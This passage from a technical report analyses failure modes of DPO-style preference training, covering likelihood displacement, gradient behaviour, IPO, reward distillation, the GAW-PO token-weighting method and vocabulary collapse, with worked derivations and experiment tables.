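They then trained two Baichuan2 chat models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, for one epoch on 5,826 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, at β = 0.1. The chosen solutions came either from the 33-billion model or from the dataset, and the rejected ones either from the 33-billion model or from a weaker Qwen model. GPT-4 graded the answers to 2,000 test problems. The changes in the table are in average log-probability per token, first for the chosen and then for the rejected responses:

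| Source of chosen / rejected | 13B: full marks | 13B: changes | 33B: full marks | 33B: changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0% | – | 25.7% | – |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | 7.9% | −0.050, −0.059 | 29.9% | −0.003, −0.004 |
| Dataset / Baichuan | 4.8% | +0.051, −0.306 | 29.2% | +0.158, −0.073 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | 4.3% | +0.068, −0.174 | 28.2% | +0.002, −0.313 |
| Dataset / Qwen | 3.2% | +0.085, −0.116 | 28.6% | +0.057, −0.078 |

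As Yan and colleagues emphasise, the best run in each column was the one in which the probability of the rejected responses fell most slowly. The best runs were also the only ones in which the *chosen* responses became less probable. If this displacement were what makes DPO perform badly, these runs should have scored worst. Among the other three 13-billion-parameter runs, a faster fall in the probability of the rejected responses went with a higher score. The 33-billion-parameter runs follow the order that Yan and colleagues expect, but neighbouring scores differ by less than the sampling error of about one point.

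A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore an unreliable sign of harm by itself. In the refusal experiment, the probability moved to compliant responses, and the fall was harmful. It caused no visible harm here, where the probability may have moved to other correct solutions.

### Do the gradients explode?

The explanation of Yan and colleagues starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities. Let x₁ and x₂ be the ratios of policy to reference probability for the chosen and the rejected response. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (x₂/x₁)^β), and its derivatives are

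−β · σ(−βΔ)/x₁ and +β · σ(−βΔ)/x₂

With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the margin is log 100 = 4.6 and σ(−0.46) is 0.387. The derivatives of the loss with respect to x₁ and x₂ are about −0.04 and 3.9. The derivative for the rejected response is therefore a hundred times larger in magnitude, and it grows without limit as x₂ goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that training eventually consists of lowering the probability of the rejected response.

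However, no optimiser adjusts x₂ directly. It changes parameters, which change the network's output scores, which change log-probabilities. A small change in log x₂ alters x₂ by x₂ times as much, and this factor cancels the division by x₂:

| x₂ | Derivative with respect to x₂ | Derivative with respect to log x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.039 |
| 10^(−6) | 20,000 | 0.020 |
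| 10^(−20) | 10^17 | 0.001 |

The derivative in the last column shrinks as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, and the derivative with respect to log x₁ always has the same size and the opposite sign. If a token has probability p, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own output score is 1 − p. With respect to another token's score, it is minus that token's probability. Neither exceeds 1 in size, so the derivative of the loss with respect to any single score is at most β in size.

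The exploding derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability is little evidence of instability. In the worked example at the start of the report, the rejected response had a log-probability of −55 under the reference model. The derivative of the loss with respect to that probability is about 4 × 10^22 before the first update, and DPO runs start from such values without trouble.

Yan and colleagues concede in an appendix that the token-level gradients of the two responses are on the same scale. They maintain that the effect still matters for whole sequences, but the cancellation above holds there too. They also contrast DPO with reward-model training, where the derivatives with respect to the two responses' rewards are equal and opposite. However, a reward corresponds to a log-probability, and they differentiate the DPO loss with respect to raw probabilities. Its derivatives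 with respect to the two log-probabilities are also equal and opposite.

A milder asymmetry remains. As a rejected token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001, its factor 1 − p rises from 0.1 to almost 1, while the factor for a chosen token that becomes nearly certain falls towards zero. This may help explain why the norm of ∇Δ grew during Kruzhilov's runs. The growth is bounded at the output scores, but the layers below can still amplify it.

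One-sided pairs thus make DPO unstable in a different way from the overflow in the DiscoPOP runs. The policy drifts without limit while its gradients shrink. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate can stop this drift, but gradient clipping cannot, because it leaves small gradients unchanged. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured such a drift at ordinary settings in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*. With a learning rate of 10^(−6) and β between 0.02 and 0.2, the margin grew in every run while both responses became less probable than under the reference model. Both probabilities fell further at smaller β.

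### What the remedies change

An unbounded margin and a falling chosen response are separate problems, and most remedies address only one:

| Change to DPO | Best margin for a one-sided pair | Supports the chosen response directly |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term on the chosen response | infinite | yes |
| Weaker penalty on the rejected response | infinite if any penalty remains at low probability | no |
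| IPO | 1/(2β) | no |
| Distillation from a reward model | reward difference divided by β | no |
| Penalty for abandoning the reference model's responses | finite | yes, if the reference model would write it |

The likelihood term adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, −γ · log π(y_c|x), to the DPO loss. Its gradient with respect to log π(y_c|x) has constant magnitude γ, while that of the DPO loss starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, a γ above 0.05 therefore outweighs the preference term from the first step, unless the implementation averages the likelihood over tokens. In the refusal experiment, the likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores. This filtering leaves the loss unchanged but discards most of the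 data, and the refusal rate fell again when they kept more than 15 per cent.

Flex-DPO, a method from Yan and colleagues, weakens the penalty on the rejected response by giving the chosen and rejected responses separate coefficients, β⁺ and β⁻. With β⁺ = 0.1, the quality of generated poems was best at β⁻ ≈ 0.08 and declined at lower values. Yan and colleagues suspect that a very small β⁻ turns the method into supervised fine-tuning. Separate coefficients also conflict with the derivation of DPO, in which the term β · log Z(x) cancels only because both responses have the same coefficient. On mathematics, the 33-billion-parameter model performed about the same with either method, earning full marks on 30.1 per cent of problems with Flex-DPO and 29.9 per cent with DPO. Xie and colleagues instead reduce the penalty without adding a setting. Other researchers weight individual tokens, as a later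 case describes.

### IPO

Azar and colleagues avoid the infinite reward by replacing the function that produces it. They write preference optimisation as maximising the average of Ψ(p) minus the usual KL penalty, where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to an alternative and Ψ is an increasing function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO corresponds to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which is infinite at p = 1. *Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p, which never exceeds 1, so the KL penalty can balance it.

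In the resulting loss each labelled pair counts twice, once in each order. The margin has a target of 1/β in the first order and 0 in the second, and averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

IPO's target for the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses, 1/(2β), is 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, whereas DPO gives it 1 at every β. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) derives a closed-form solution proportional to 1/β.

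The price is a gradient that depends on β in the opposite way from DPO's. The slope at Δ = 0 is −1/β, so a *smaller* β gives a larger first push. Authors scale the loss differently, however, and the scale changes the slope without moving the minimum:

| Loss | Starting slope | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| IPO as (Δ − 1/(2β))² | −1/β | −100 |
| IPO as β(Δ − 1/(2β))² | −1 | −1 |
| IPO as (βΔ − ½)² | −β | −0.01 |
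| DPO | −β/2 | −0.005 |

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses the first form, Azar and colleagues use the second in their algorithm, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses the third. If ∇Δ has a norm of 250, the first form starts with a gradient norm of 25,000 at β = 0.01. Plain SGD at a learning rate suited to DPO would probably diverge, and clipping to a norm of 1 would take effect from the first step. AdamW cancels most of the constant factor. In every form, the loss's slope grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so a badly misranked pair can have a much larger gradient than under DPO.

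A finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that a pair with zero IPO loss stays misranked if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, which is 5 at β = 0.1. Fisch and colleagues found that if the data contain "B beats A" and "C beats B", IPO puts C above A by twice the target. Adding the consistent judgement "C beats A" shrinks that gap to four thirds of the target, although it should strengthen the case for C.

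IPO does not prevent displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but does not constrain each probability individually. Razin and colleagues observed displacement under IPO in their one-token experiments.

### Distillation and pessimism

Fisch and colleagues bring the reward model back without the reinforcement learning. They train a reward model on the comparisons and then fit the policy with the squared loss

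(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − βΔ)²

The target for Δ is finite because the reward model's outputs are finite. IPO has the same structure but uses a fixed reward difference instead of a learned one. Because the reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also propose *pessimistic* variants, which maximise the improvement over the reference model under the least favourable of several plausible reward models. In practice this adds a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), the usual divergence with its arguments swapped, which is large when the policy gives little probability to responses that the reference model would write.

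The penalty also makes the best margin finite in plain DPO. If it pulls on each log-probability with a force of β/α, where α is above 2, and the chosen response's probability is held fixed, the optimum is at

βΔ = log(α − 1)

This is the same margin as for a pair on which one judge in α disagrees. With α = 10 and β = 0.1, Δ is 22.

The main experiment tested the variants on biased data. Fisch and colleagues relabelled a set of Reddit summaries with an "oracle" reward model, which tends to prefer longer summaries. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. They trained policies based on PaLM 2-XS for 10,000 steps and scored the results with the oracle. For each method, they tuned the regularisation strength over seven values, from 0.01 to 100 for the DPO variants and 0.01 to 25 for IPO.

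When the longer summary won half the time or less, all three variants with distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The best of the three used distillation from an ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary won more than 60 per cent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimism without distillation did no better than the distillation methods, so a finite optimum alone does not seem to explain the gains. The ensemble's design also gave it an advantage, because its members differed in length bias, which was the bias being tested. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training brought no gain.

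The experiment provides little evidence about infinite margins, because Fisch and colleagues selected models on validation data, which would have discarded DPO checkpoints that had drifted too far. On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, without an added bias, the gains over DPO were small. The ensemble method beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.8 per cent of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2 per cent. Against DPO directly, the ensemble won 49.7 per cent of comparisons and lost 46.9 per cent, while single-model distillation won and lost 48.2 per cent each. These methods require the user to train one to five reward models, but the reward models score the training pairs only once and the policy never has to generate text during training.

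*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that obtains pessimism without a reward model. PEPO trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them by a worst-case rule that favours responses on which they agree. For policies with a separate parameter for each response, the paper proves a guarantee that requires the data to cover what one good policy would write, whereas comparable guarantees for DPO require coverage of every policy. PEPO replaces the work of training reward models with that of training several policies, each on only a fraction of the pairs.

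## A DPO sweep in which weaker regularisation destroyed the model

When Kruzhilov cut β far enough, the policy stayed close to the reference model. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) lowered β through much of the same range with a different optimiser, and at β = 0.002 standard DPO lost almost all of its performance on 11 benchmarks. They attribute this to the penalty that DPO puts on the correct parts of rejected responses. Their method, which weakens that penalty token by token, got its best results at the same β.

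### The sweep

Dutulescu and colleagues started from the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They filtered the preference data its developers had used to English, single-turn examples of up to 2,048 tokens, which left about 209,000 pairs. Each run trained all the model's parameters for one epoch in batches of 128, or about 1,630 updates. The optimiser was 8-bit AdamW, which stores its running averages in compressed form, with a peak learning rate of 10^(−5). The seven values of β were 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002.

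The eleven benchmarks all have answers that a program can check. Four are in mathematics, two in reasoning, three in coding and two in question answering. Standard DPO did best near β = 0.02 and got sharply worse at lower values. Its scores collapsed in all four categories, most severely in coding, reasoning and question answering.

Dutulescu and colleagues publish the sweep only as score curves, without sample outputs, margins or KL divergences, so it is unclear what the ruined model wrote. A model with NaN parameters would also score close to zero. But the scores were already falling at β = 0.01 and fell further at 0.005, which looks more like gradual degradation of the text than a single overflow.

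The sweep's learning rate was high for DPO. In a separate comparison of methods, Dutulescu and colleagues trained standard DPO at 2 × 10^(−6), a fifth of that rate. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family, gives a still lower rate of 10^(−6) for DPO, with β = 5 in a loss that averages log-ratios over tokens. In the usual loss, which sums the log-ratios, that corresponds to β = 0.01 for responses of 500 tokens and 0.005 for responses of 1,000 tokens. The official model may therefore have trained successfully at values of β where the sweep's DPO runs failed. *Olmo 3* also reports that performance rises to an optimum that depends on the task, and that further tuning does harm. Because the sweep used only one learning rate, it can't establish a value of β below which DPO is unsafe in general.

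### Correct tokens in a rejected response

DPO pushes down the log-probability of every token in a rejected response with the same weight, although few rejected responses are wrong throughout. One training prompt asks for a classification of several oxides. The rejected answer copies the chemical formulas correctly but calls an acidic oxide strongly basic, and DPO penalises the formulas as much as the mistake.

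The chosen answer contains the same formulas, and DPO raises their probability there while lowering it in the rejected answer. Both changes act on the same parameters, so lowering a token's probability in the rejected answer can also lower it in the chosen one, which is a token-level version of likelihood displacement.

Dutulescu and colleagues suggest that stronger optimisation at small β does part of the damage by amplifying the penalty on correct tokens. "Amplifying" is not quite right, since a smaller β makes the penalty smaller at the start, but the penalty also fades more slowly, which matters more with AdamW.

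### How GAW-PO sets the weights

GAW-PO (the name refers to gradient-aligned weights) estimates how much penalising each rejected token would harm the chosen response. Let g_t be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability and g⁺ the gradient of the chosen response's. A small step of size η along −g_t makes the rejected token less probable. To first order, it changes the chosen response's log-probability by

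−η · ⟨g_t, g⁺⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product. If the inner product is positive, penalising the token also hurts the chosen response. If it is negative, the penalty helps.

Calculating a separate gradient over seven billion parameters for every token would take far too much compute. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore attach about 160 million parameters to the model, built from the largest singular components of its weight matrices, and take gradients with respect to only those. They use these parameters only for measurement and never train them.

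The calculation for each pair starts with the chosen response. It divides each token's gradient by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, and adds the results to get g⁺. The divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the token's gradient with respect to the output scores, which is 0.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 1.6 for one with p = 0.2. Without this rescaling, low-probability tokens would dominate the sum. Averaging g⁺ over the whole dataset gives a second direction, meant to capture what chosen responses have in common.

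Each rejected token then gets two inner products, one with its own pair's direction and one with the dataset's, and the larger becomes its score s_t. The weight is

w_t = σ(−s_t/s_max)

where s_max is the largest absolute score in that response. Suppose three tokens score 4, 0 and −2. Dividing by 4 gives 1, 0 and −0.5, and the weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. In the chemistry example, "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong.

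Training then proceeds as in DPO, except that the rejected response's log-ratio is a weighted sum over its tokens. The weights come from the starting model and stay fixed, although the gradients they are based on change during training. The loss also no longer follows exactly from the KL-regularised objective, so β is no longer precisely the strength of a KL penalty.

The weights in GAW-PO fall between 0.27 and 0.73, because the quantity inside the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1. Dutulescu and colleagues describe a wider range, from 0 to 1, with 1 equal to the standard DPO penalty. Under their formula, a token unrelated to the chosen response still loses half its penalty, and even the most harmful token loses more than a quarter. The mean weight was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the total penalty on rejected responses and also redistributes what is left.

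Earlier methods choose the weights differently. TIS-DPO uses the gap in a token's probability between two models trained towards opposite preferences. TI-DPO uses the size of a gradient, which measures how much a token matters but not whether penalising it would hurt the chosen response. AAO looks for similar tokens in the other response by comparing input embeddings. Input embeddings don't depend on context, so a wrong "2" counts as shared if the chosen response contains a "2" anywhere.

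Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours on H200s, compared with about 40 for a full training run. It took this little compute because forward-mode differentiation gives the inner product of every token's gradient with a given direction in one pass, without storing the gradients. The weights do not depend on β, so they were computed only once for the whole sweep. For a single run, the method takes about two and a half times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

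### How much of the rescue comes from choosing tokens

At β = 0.002, GAW-PO averaged 47.82, higher than standard DPO's best result in the sweep. Its score was still rising as β fell to this value, the smallest in the sweep, so it is unknown whether or where GAW-PO would fail.

Two control runs at the same β separate the halving of the penalty from its redistribution. One gave every rejected token the weight 0.489. The other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The scores are averages over three runs, in per cent:

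| Benchmark | Before DPO | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 68.84 | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 56.38 | 59.11 | 55.85 | 54.20 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.30 | 30.01 | 28.01 | 26.15 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 44.40 | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
| MMLU (questions) | 66.75 | 69.98 | 68.03 | 67.86 |
| MATH | 67.70 | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 |
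| Omega 500 (mathematics) | 11.53 | 12.33 | 13.20 | 13.53 |
| Average of all 11 | 39.86 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Uniform weights contain no information about which tokens are correct, yet with them the model went from losing nearly all its performance to averaging almost six points above the starting model. Most of the improvement therefore came from weakening the penalty as a whole. This is evidence against correct tokens being the main cause of the collapse, though they may well contribute to it.

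Choosing the tokens added 2.09 points. Almost four fifths of that gain came from the three coding benchmarks, and more than half came from HumanEval+ alone. Shared correct content is plausibly most common in code, where two programs may differ in a single line. But the HumanEval+ score was sensitive to details of the method. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the single dataset direction with the averages of two clusters of chosen gradients, the score fell to 63.01, about the same as with uniform weights. With four or eight clusters, it was back above 75.

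A calculation that is not in their paper suggests why halving the penalty helps so much. DPO gives the same loss to a policy that changes the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by +10 and −10 and to one that changes them by −10 and −30. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected response, the first policy's margin is 10 + 4.9 = 14.9 and the second's is −10 + 14.7 = 4.7. The weighted loss is therefore clearly lower for the policy that raises the probability of the chosen response. Flex-DPO's smaller coefficient on rejected responses has the same effect.

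*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) offers independent evidence that supporting the chosen response matters. Its experiments trained the same OLMo 3 checkpoint, among others, on groups of good and bad responses to each prompt. The learning rate was 10^(−6), and β was at least 2 on per-token averages. For a 1,000-token response, a β of 2 on the average corresponds to 0.002 on the sum. At β = 2, the OLMo model's chosen responses became much less probable relative to the reference under all four group losses. Adding a likelihood term on the chosen responses largely prevented this.

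The effect on scores is clearest in their runs with a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, also at β = 2. Its average on mathematics was 19.5 before preference training. The table gives the average at the end:

| Loss | Without the likelihood term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on single pairs | 10.8 | 21.5 |
| A group loss on average log-ratios | 1.2 | 19.7 |

The likelihood term does not distinguish correct from incorrect tokens either, and it needs no gradient calculation beforehand. Dutulescu and colleagues did not include it as a baseline, so it is unknown whether it would match GAW-PO at β = 0.002 with less compute.

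### The comparison at β = 0.1

At the common default of β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99, compared with 41.02 for standard DPO and 41.34 for TIS-DPO, the best of the other methods. It came first on eight of the 11 benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 29.76, below both DPO's 33.26 and the 31.47 of the model before preference training. It also trailed DPO on Omega 500 and the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but those gaps are within the variation between runs.

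GAW-PO was trained with a learning rate of 10^(−5) and DPO with 2 × 10^(−6), so GAW-PO's one-point lead could come from its higher learning rate. In the sweep, where both used 10^(−5), they behaved similarly at this β.

All of these tests have fixed right answers, so the sweep does not measure the quality of open-ended responses, which preference training usually aims to improve. A policy can get better at mathematics and worse at conversation, and these scores would not show the decline. In Kruzhilov's runs on UltraFeedback, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 lowered the length-controlled win rate by 14 points but accuracy on a checkable instruction-following test by less than two points.

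### Why small β stopped one sweep and wrecked the other

The two sweeps conflict less than their outcomes suggest. In Kruzhilov's sweep, the KL divergence was still close to its peak at β = 0.002, the smallest value that Dutulescu and colleagues tested. It remains unclear why AdamW would move the policy so much further from the reference model, and whether AdamW would also stall at β = 0.0005.

The explanation proposed here combines Kruzhilov's analysis of AdamW with the DPO gradient. Neither paper uses it to explain the other's sweep, and no one has tested it directly.

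At every β in the OLMo sweep, AdamW should cancel the constant factor β in the DPO slope. What remains is σ(−βΔ), which starts at ½ and acts as a brake by reducing the pull of pairs whose margins have grown. It falls to 0.1 when βΔ = log 9 ≈ 2.2:

| β | Margin at which σ(−βΔ) falls to 0.1 | σ(−βΔ) at a margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.00005 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 0.007 |
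| 0.02 | 110 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 0.27 |
| 0.005 | 439 | 0.38 |
| 0.002 | 1,099 | 0.45 |

A margin of 1,099 is very large compared with those in Kruzhilov's run at β = 0.002, where the average on validation pairs was 122 and 95 per cent of pairs were below about 607. If margins in the OLMo runs were similar, the factor σ(−βΔ) hardly reduced the gradient at β = 0.002, and AdamW kept taking nearly full-size steps that lowered the probability of rejected responses. The loss would then differ little from the one Rafailov and colleagues used to train a baseline without that factor, and that model ended up repeating the word "when".

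AdamW cancels a small β because β is constant from the first step, but it does not fully cancel a small σ(−βΔ), because the sigmoid falls during the run. The sigmoid can therefore still slow training. AdamW's average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand steps, and the whole run had only about 1,630. If a steady gradient drops to a fifth of its size after 500 steps, AdamW's steps are still only about a third of their normal size 500 steps later. The sigmoid also changes the direction of the update. At β = 0.1, pairs with large margins contribute little and the remaining pairs determine where the policy goes next, whereas at β = 0.002 nearly all pairs continue to contribute with similar strength.

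Some of Kruzhilov's other experiments support the explanation. With Adam and the centred-softplus loss, which should train almost like DPO at ordinary β, the runs at β = 0 and 0.002 learned most aggressively and the run at 0.015 was comparatively weak. Under SGD, the comparisons that kept the learning rate times β constant are a partial test, because they remove β from the initial step much as AdamW does. In every one, the policy with the smaller β ended further from the reference. After half an epoch on UltraFeedback, the KL per token was already about three times as large at β = 0.01 (0.47) as at β = 0.02 (0.15). But none of these SGD comparisons changed β by more than a factor of three, and none was reported to destroy the model.

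### Experiments that would test the explanation

The most direct test would train OLMo 3 with the β = 0.1 loss multiplied by 0.02. Its gradient would start out identical to that of DPO at β = 0.002, but the sigmoid weight on each pair's gradient would fall to a fifth of its starting value at a margin of 22 instead of 1,099. If the model collapsed because this weight stayed high at β = 0.002, the new run should behave like an ordinary one at β = 0.1. If the new run also collapsed, the cause would be the small gradients themselves, perhaps through rounding in the 8-bit optimiser.

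A second experiment would repeat Kruzhilov's sweep with AdamW, down to β = 0.0005. If the explanation is right, the KL divergence will stay high at that value, whereas under SGD it fell to 0.04. The experiment should also include scores for the generated text, since a large KL divergence does not by itself mean a model is ruined.

Testing the role of the learning rate requires separate runs at β = 0.002 with learning rates of 2 × 10^(−6) and 10^(−6). A slower run might never reach the region where the text degenerates, even with regularisation this weak. At about 40 GPU-hours each, the two runs would together take little more compute than calculating GAW-PO's weights once, and they might show that a lower learning rate is enough to prevent the collapse.

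## Vocabulary collapse behind a high ranking accuracy

The benchmark scores from the OLMo sweep show that the model broke, but not what it wrote. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) examines text generated by models that broke in preference training and traces the damage to one shift in the network's last layer. Its main model, Llama-2-7B, picked out the best of four responses in 99.5 per cent of unseen cases, but when it had to write a response, it nearly always repeated the token "textt".

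### What the models wrote

The main dataset has 5,383 driving situations, each with four responses ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. The loss scores a response by its average log-probability per token, s, and uses no reference model. With only two responses it becomes

−log σ(β(s_c − s_r))

which is SimPO without its target margin. On most of the driving data β was 0.12. Li and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter at a learning rate of 10^(−5) for 504 steps, or three passes over the data, which they call the base budget.

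To find out where the probability went, Li and colleagues fed rejected responses to the trained model and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the base model. In the Llama-2 run, the token "textt" gained 89 per cent of the probability that other tokens had lost, a state they call a *vocabulary well*. They also sampled responses and classed 96 per cent of them as degenerate, based on a count of repeated phrases.

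Counting repetitions misses some degenerate outputs. Gemma-2-9B had no degenerate samples by the standard count, yet 11 of the 12 samples that Li and colleagues saved cycled through forms of the word "crash". Other models degenerated only after finishing a normal answer. Still others produced strings of unrelated words, which contain no repetition but are very improbable under the base model.

Of the 17 base models tested, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed within six times the base budget. A run counted as collapsed if one token received most of the released probability, even if the samples looked acceptable. In three of the 14 (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B), at most 22 per cent of samples were visibly degenerate. Llama-3.2-3B stayed nearly as fluent as before, even at six times the budget. Llama-2-7B also collapsed to "textt" when Li and colleagues trained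 all its parameters, so the collapse does not depend on adapters.

### How one offset takes over

A token's score is the inner product of the last layer's vector h with the token's own vector, as in the earlier example of "No" and "Never". Li and colleagues subtracted the base model's h from the trained model's at every position of the rejected responses and called the average difference the *common-mode offset*. It pointed in nearly the same direction for every prompt, and the offsets of chosen and rejected responses had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.996. *D-STEER* (Raina, 2025) also found that DPO's changes to the upper layers lie mostly along one direction.

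A made-up example with three tokens shows why a ranking loss does little to stop such an offset. Suppose the base model gives "brake" a score of 6, "accelerate" 5 and "textt" −4. "Brake" is the chosen answer and "accelerate" the rejected one. The offset raises the score of "textt" and leaves the other two alone:

| Rise in the score of "textt" | brake | accelerate | textt | log P(brake) − log P(accelerate) | KL from the base model |
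|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% | 1 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 99.1% | 1 | 10.2 |

At β = 0.12 the loss is 0.635 in every row, because both answers lose probability by the same factor and the difference between their log-probabilities stays the same. A model in the last row therefore still ranks the pair correctly, even though it almost always writes "textt".

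The example also shows how abruptly the well appears. "Textt" starts 10 points behind the leading token, and little happens until the offset has closed that gap. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the rise to the gap the *dose*. In 510 snapshots of ten collapsing models, no well led at a majority of positions while the median dose was below one. Once the median dose reached one, the takeover took 100 to 300 steps. A dose above one does not guarantee a well, since it reached 2.75 in the fluent Llama-3.2-3B.

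The cancellation is only approximate because real responses differ in their tokens and contexts. For four collapsing runs, Li and colleagues added the learned offset to the base model's hidden vectors, and the scores of both responses fell by 15 to 65 nats per token. (A fall of one nat divides a probability by 2.7.) The difference between the scores changed by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats.

### Evidence that the offset is the cause

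Adding the offset to an untrained model made the well token dominate on every held-out prompt, but adding random vectors of the same length produced no well. In the collapsed Llama-2 model, subtracting half of the offset's effect on the token scores cut degenerate samples from 100 per cent to none on 60 prompts. The model then wrote normal text, but still not in the training data's answer format.

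Li and colleagues also tested whether the scores had simply grown too large overall. Penalising their total size reduced it 2.5-fold, but the well still held about 65 per cent of the released probability.

The subtraction experiment suggests a stronger conclusion than the paper's own. In the collapsed model, chosen responses averaged −13.4 nats per token and rejected ones −65.0, a difference of 51.6. With the whole offset subtracted, the averages were −5.3 and −25.0, a difference of 19.6. The offset therefore contributed about 32 nats per token to the trained model's margin, although it contributed almost nothing when added to the base model. The rest of the training probably counteracted the offset in chosen responses but not in rejected ones. If so, the offset comes to lower the loss, which would help explain why it grows so large.

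### β, learning rate and training length

A ranking loss widens the margin Δ between the preferred and rejected responses until the gradient weight σ(−βΔ) becomes small. Li and colleagues treat a scaled margin βΔ of 5 as the stopping point, because the weight has by then fallen to about 1 per cent of its initial value. They call the corresponding margin per token the loss's *demand*. For a loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens, the demand is 5/β, or 42 nats at β = 0.12. DPO sums them over the response instead, so at β = 0.1 and 182 tokens its demand is only 5/(0.1 × 182), about 0.3 nats.

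They compared the losses on a second dataset, some 15,700 pairs from UltraFeedback. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's:

| Loss and starting model | Budget | Demand, in nats | Dose | Degenerate samples | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, β = 0.12, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
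| The same with a reference model | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, β = 2.5, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| The same, training all parameters | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, β = 2, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| The same | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, β = 0.1, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1, Llama-2-7B | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

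Adding a reference model did not prevent the vocabulary collapse. It changes each pair's starting point, but the loss is still unaffected when the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount.

In the sweep over β, averaged losses formed a well at β = 0.2 and below. An offset has to close a median gap of 17.5 nats on these data, and the demand exceeds this gap when β is below about 0.29. A larger β avoided the well, but at β = 1 and 10 the models drifted into improbable strings of words instead.

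Demand is only a rough guide, however. SimPO trained on all parameters passed a dose of one at around step 3,000 with a demand of only 2.4 nats. Li and colleagues took DPO down to β = 0.0003, where the demand is about 92 nats, but the dose never passed one. Response length may explain the difference, though they do not test this. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 164, an offset that lowers every token's log-probability by one nat lowers DPO's margin by 36 nats. This raises the DPO loss, so training counteracts the offset, while a loss averaged over tokens does not change. When the rejected response is longer, the offset raises the margin and lowers the DPO loss.

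More models collapsed with longer training. Six collapsed at the base budget, three more at three times that budget and five at six times, although several models were not trained for the intermediate lengths. When Li and colleagues trained all parameters, the onset of collapse depended on the learning rate summed over all steps. Runs of Llama-2 at 5 × 10^(−7) and 10^(−6) both collapsed at a sum of about 1.7 × 10^(−4), so halving the rate delayed collapse without preventing it. From these two runs they predicted that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. The evidence for this rule is limited to these three runs of one model.

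### Ranking accuracy against outside judges

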